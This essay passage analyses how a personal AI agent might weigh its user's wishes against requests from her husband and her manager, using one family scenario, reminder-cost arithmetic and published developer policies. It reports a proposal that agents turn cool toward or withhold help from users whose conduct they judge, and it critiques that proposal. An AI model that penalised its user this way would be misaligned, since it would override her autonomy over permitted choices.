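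Marta's personal agent reminds her about Leo, and she replies, "Not now, I'm staying." Jonas and her manager, Helen, can also message the agent. Jonas writes, "Keep reminding her until she leaves." Helen writes, "Please don't let anything interrupt her tonight." If Marta stays, Jonas will have to leave his shift early and lose $40 in pay. Leo will be bored but safe, because the club's staff wait with him until somebody comes.

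### Loyalty to the user alone

Lawyers and trustees have to put the people they serve ahead of themselves. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that American law place a similar duty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance. The duty would fall on the companies because software isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. This would require new legislation or regulation because, under the existing law of agency, the person being served is expected to control the agent's actions directly.

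The proposed duty has four parts. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent. They couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermined the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. They would also need her explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough by itself, because the user never sees the options her agent passed over.

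The rule on data explains what is wrong with the insurer's secret arrangement. A lawyer who trades shares using what a client told him is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a medication agent that passes a patient's answers to her insurer without her consent wrongs her even if she ends up healthier.

The best argument for loyalty is that few people would knowingly give an agent access to their mail, bank account and calendar if other people could direct it, because it could infer an illness or a debt they had never mentioned. Other people can also usually look after their own interests. Jonas can phone his wife, and Helen's company has its own managers and software. Courts work partly on this principle, by letting each side have a loyal lawyer and leaving the judging to someone else.

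Trusts offer a useful comparison for agents that someone other than the user bought. The person who creates a trust may supply all the money, but the trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiary. By the same reasoning, if Jonas had paid for Marta's agent and set it up, the agent would still owe loyalty to Marta.

A loyal agent would tell Marta what Jonas and Helen had written and obey neither of them. It could add, "Jonas will have to leave his shift. Shall I tell him now?" Telling him now would serve her as well as him, since he will be angrier if he finds out at six.

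However, Leo has no agent of his own. Marta might also ask hers to tell Jonas, falsely, that her train was cancelled. A lawyer would have to refuse a similar request, because professional rules forbid lying to other people for a client. The American Bar Association's model rules also let lawyers break a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. So even the professions that supply the model for loyalty have never owed clients unlimited loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues focus mostly on companies that profit at users' expense, and their proposal gives little guidance on conflicts between a user and someone like her husband.

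### Balancing everyone's interests

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Iason Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. The paper considers an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. That includes an assistant that exploits its users to serve its developer, one that harms everybody else to serve its user, and one that sacrifices its user for society.

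*The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Arianna Manzini and colleagues, focuses on the user. Lange, Keeling and colleagues, in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025), summarise it as arguing that a relationship with an assistant should benefit the user overall, promote her personal growth and respect her autonomy.

Scale makes the case for balancing much stronger. One parent who stays late at work causes limited trouble. If ten million agents each helped their user shift a small burden onto whoever complained least, the total burden would be large, and it would fall mostly on people who had no agent. An agent that balances interests also counts Leo's, even if no one has promised him anything.

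But Marta's agent would struggle to weigh Leo's evening against Jonas's pay, Helen's bid and Marta's career, because it knows little about any of them. If it gave weight to every interest that people reported to it, Jonas and Helen would soon learn to supply the facts that suited them. Helen would describe each bid as critical, and Jonas would mention tears. Jonas and Helen, who write to the agent more persuasively than Marta does, would then be helping it decide how she spends her evening.

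A developer could instead do the balancing in advance, when it writes the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes roughly this position. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, and has them follow a ranked set of instructions instead. This avoids the bidding contest between Jonas and Helen, but someone still has to decide on the rule for Marta's case.

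### Holding the user to account

Lange and colleagues consider the earlier work incomplete because it sets standards for the assistant but none for the user. Manzini and Geoff Keeling worked on both. Good friends object when a friend drinks too much, treats them badly or abuses a waiter. An agent that puts up with everything may let its user harm herself or other people, and may teach her to expect the same patience from humans.

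Lange and colleagues therefore want an agent's support to depend on how its user behaves. They propose three responses:

- **Distancing:** the agent becomes cooler or offers a more basic level of help.
- **Disengaging:** it refuses particular requests.
- **Discouraging:** it gives corrective feedback or asks something that makes the user reflect.

An agent's response should be proportionate to the offence. It should normally start mild and escalate only after a clear violation or a pattern of bad behaviour.

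This works best when the user wants the agent's help doing something wrong. If Marta asks it to falsely claim that a train was cancelled, it should refuse. The refusal puts little pressure on her, since she can still write the lie herself, and it protects Jonas from an agent that could lie more fluently than she can.

Suppose instead that Marta only says she is staying. "Leo is expecting you. Who will fetch him?" is mild discouragement, and the agent can fairly ask it once. Going further is much harder to justify. A personal agent that turned cool towards her would be doing something close to sulking, which Noggle lists as a manipulative method, and it would become less helpful just when Leo needed somebody to arrange a lift.

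Jonas can rebuke Marta for breaking her promise to him, but it isn't clear how an agent would acquire the standing to do so, especially when its idea of a good parent comes from the company that trained it.

Lange and colleagues leave open which norms users should answer to and how to balance accountability against autonomy. That is reasonable in a short paper that proposes a framework, but Marta's agent has to settle both questions at five o'clock. They also accept that people can't be accountable for what they weren't responsible for, but the agent can't know whether Marta is neglecting her son or whether Helen threatened at lunch to fire her.

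### Counting what the user has accepted

Fourth, an agent could weigh another person's interests only to the extent that its user has accepted an obligation to serve them. This view fits Gilbert's account of promises, though it is less developed in writing about AI than the other three.

Under this approach, Jonas's interest counts because Marta promised to collect Leo, while Helen's doesn't because Marta's contract ended at five, although Marta may have good reasons of her own to stay. The agent doesn't have to decide who matters more, and neither Jonas nor Helen gains anything by exaggerating. The approach also respects Marta, because the agent reminds her of her own words rather than somebody's ideal of motherhood.

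Jonas's claim has the same limits as Nina's had over the car inspection. The agent can pass on what he wrote, but he can't require it to keep pressing Marta after she has refused.

But people also have duties they never accepted. A parent who has promised nothing must still collect her six-year-old from school, and the child can't release her from that duty. Paul's share of the housework and Grace's court date may be duties of this kind too. A frightened partner, meanwhile, may accept obligations that nobody should hold her to.

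Defenders of this view can reply that it covers only how far an agent should press its user on other people's behalf, not everything the user ought to do. This reply works well for Paul and Grace, because Lena and the court can speak for themselves, but it works poorly for a child in danger, who may not be able to.

So the agent needs an exception, much like the lawyer's, for serious danger to someone else. If the club has closed and Leo is alone on the street, the agent should tell Jonas immediately, whatever Marta has said. If Leo is indoors with the staff, the agent should ask Marta whether it may tell Jonas and accept her answer, since the club will phone him soon anyway.

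With that exception, loyalty and accepted obligations are compatible. The agent works for Marta and takes no instructions from Jonas or Helen. Her promises help determine what is worth mentioning to her, and the agent should stop when she refuses. Balancing interests is a better guide for the people who write the rules than for the agent. Accountability is most convincing as a reason to refuse to help with a wrong.

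### Forty dollars that belong to somebody else

The earlier calculation of how many reminders to send involved a $40 late fee that the user herself would have paid. In Marta's case, the $40 is Jonas's lost pay. Suppose the other numbers are the same, so the first, second and third reminders raise the chance that she goes by 20, 6 and 2 percentage points.

| Reminder | Expected saving for Jonas | Annoyance to Marta | Net gain, counting only Marta | Net gain, counting both equally |
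|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $7.00 |
| Second | $2.40 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $1.40 |
| Third | $0.80 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.20 |

If we count only Marta's costs and gains, even the first reminder has a net loss of $1. An agent that weighed only its user's interests would never remind them of a promise that benefited only someone else. Most people would find such an agent useless and rather unpleasant.

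Somebody who believes in loyalty should answer that the calculation takes too narrow a view of Marta's interests. She presumably wants to keep her word. If keeping it is worth *v* dollars to her, the first reminder is worth sending when

0.20*v* > 1

which means when *v* is more than $5. The second needs a *v* of about $17 and the third needs $50. Nearly every parent would pass the $5 test. But once Marta has read the first reminder and decided to stay, her decision is better evidence about *v* than the agent's guess was.

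A balancing agent has to choose how much a dollar of Jonas's counts compared with a dollar of Marta's. If it weighs them equally, it sends two reminders. It would send the third only if his dollar counted for more than $1.25 of hers. The sum also grows with the number of people affected, so a large enough group could outweigh her refusal, just as a large enough late fee could.

Simple addition gives a strange result for the electricity bill too. The company receives the $40 late fee that the user pays, so her loss and its gain cancel out. Ignoring whatever the late payment costs the company, a reminder would leave the two of them $1 worse off in total. Gabriel and colleagues don't propose adding up dollars like this, but anyone who wants an agent to balance interests has to explain why it should remind her about the bill at all.

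On the accountability view, the agent should respond to the broken promise, and the $40 affects how firm the response should be. It could send a reminder that had almost no chance of working, simply because Marta ought to hear it. If obligations count only when she has accepted them, Jonas's $40 matters because of her promise, and would stop mattering if he wrote that his shift had been cancelled. The agent would give no weight to a neighbour who would also lose $40 if she stayed at work, but to whom she had promised nothing.

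Marta's duty to collect Leo can therefore matter even when keeping her promise would leave her worse off. Promises are useful because they hold even when the person who made them would gain more by breaking them, and Jonas took the shift because he could rely on Marta. So a net loss of $1 to her doesn't make the reminder a disservice, because it gives her the chance to do something she has good reason to do. Her duty justifies the agent in telling her that she is about to break a promise, but because the duty is hers, it doesn't make the agent responsible for stopping her.

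### What developers let operators do

Suppose that Marta's employer is the agent's operator instead. It then matters what the agent's developer permits.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) names three "principals" on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, operators and users. It lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and give them basic safety information if a life is at risk. It also shouldn't manipulate users against their interests, for instance through threats or false urgency, or help an operator act illegally against them, such as by collecting their data without authorisation.

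Marta's employer could therefore limit the agent to work tasks. The agent would then be unable to find Leo a lift, but it should tell Marta that. The employer couldn't have it falsely claim that the client will walk away at six.

An instruction like "If somebody wants to leave before a bid is finished, remind her that her colleagues are counting on her" is harder to judge. The statement may well be true, and hearing it once could be useful. But an agent that repeats it every evening because doing so keeps people at their desks is exploiting their guilt. Claude might see only one evening's conversation, so the best place to catch this is the operator's instructions.

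Under Anthropic's rules, people outside the conversation have no authority over Claude. If an email contains an instruction, Claude should treat it as information and act on what its principals want. Neither Jonas nor Helen could command Marta's personal agent unless Marta or its operator had given them that power. But Claude should still be considerate towards outsiders, and it shouldn't harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf, which rules out the lie about the cancelled train. This is similar to a lawyer's loyalty to a client, which also has limits.

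In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany observes that the constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. Anthropic does have Claude consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but otherwise wants no special treatment in Claude's advice. OpenAI also lists protecting its "license to operate" among its goals. Protecting such interests needn't be disloyal to users, since lawyers also have licences to protect. But a client can look up what would get a lawyer disbarred, while Shany finds Anthropic's section on its more specific guidelines very brief and abstract.

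On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its rules for its models, organising them around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (its word for operators) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. One of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That should cover Jonas and Leo, but it leaves open how much weight their interests should get.

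Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The "red lines", which no operator or user can override, haven't changed either. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included a commitment not to let anyone use the models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. An employer that used a model to wear down its staff would cross that line, but one that had it exaggerate a single deadline might not.

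OpenAI now lets users override its rule about controlling and communicating an action's side effects, which they previously couldn't do. This could matter to outsiders like Jonas, because what happens to them is often a side effect of something the user wanted. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but mentions that Claude Opus predicted it would make no practical difference, given what users could already do.

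In a new passage that fits Marta's situation well, OpenAI notes that a user may realise on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model may raise this and help the user think it through, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. So Marta's agent could write, "You told Jonas you would fetch Leo. Do you still want to stay?" If she says yes, it can't keep pressing her on the grounds that it expects her to regret this tomorrow. OpenAI also added a note against getting round a restriction by delegating, so the agent couldn't ask Jonas's agent to nag her instead.

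Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model anything about difficult cases. Marta's case would be a better example, because she is competent, her promise is real, her son is safe, and two people with some claim on her attention want opposite things.

These are company policies, and anyone running an open-source agent can ignore them. American law doesn't fill the gap yet. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, which would forbid agents to benefit their providers to the detriment of users. Even if Congress passed it, it would do little for a user whose agent had started taking orders from her husband, because the rule concerns benefits to providers.
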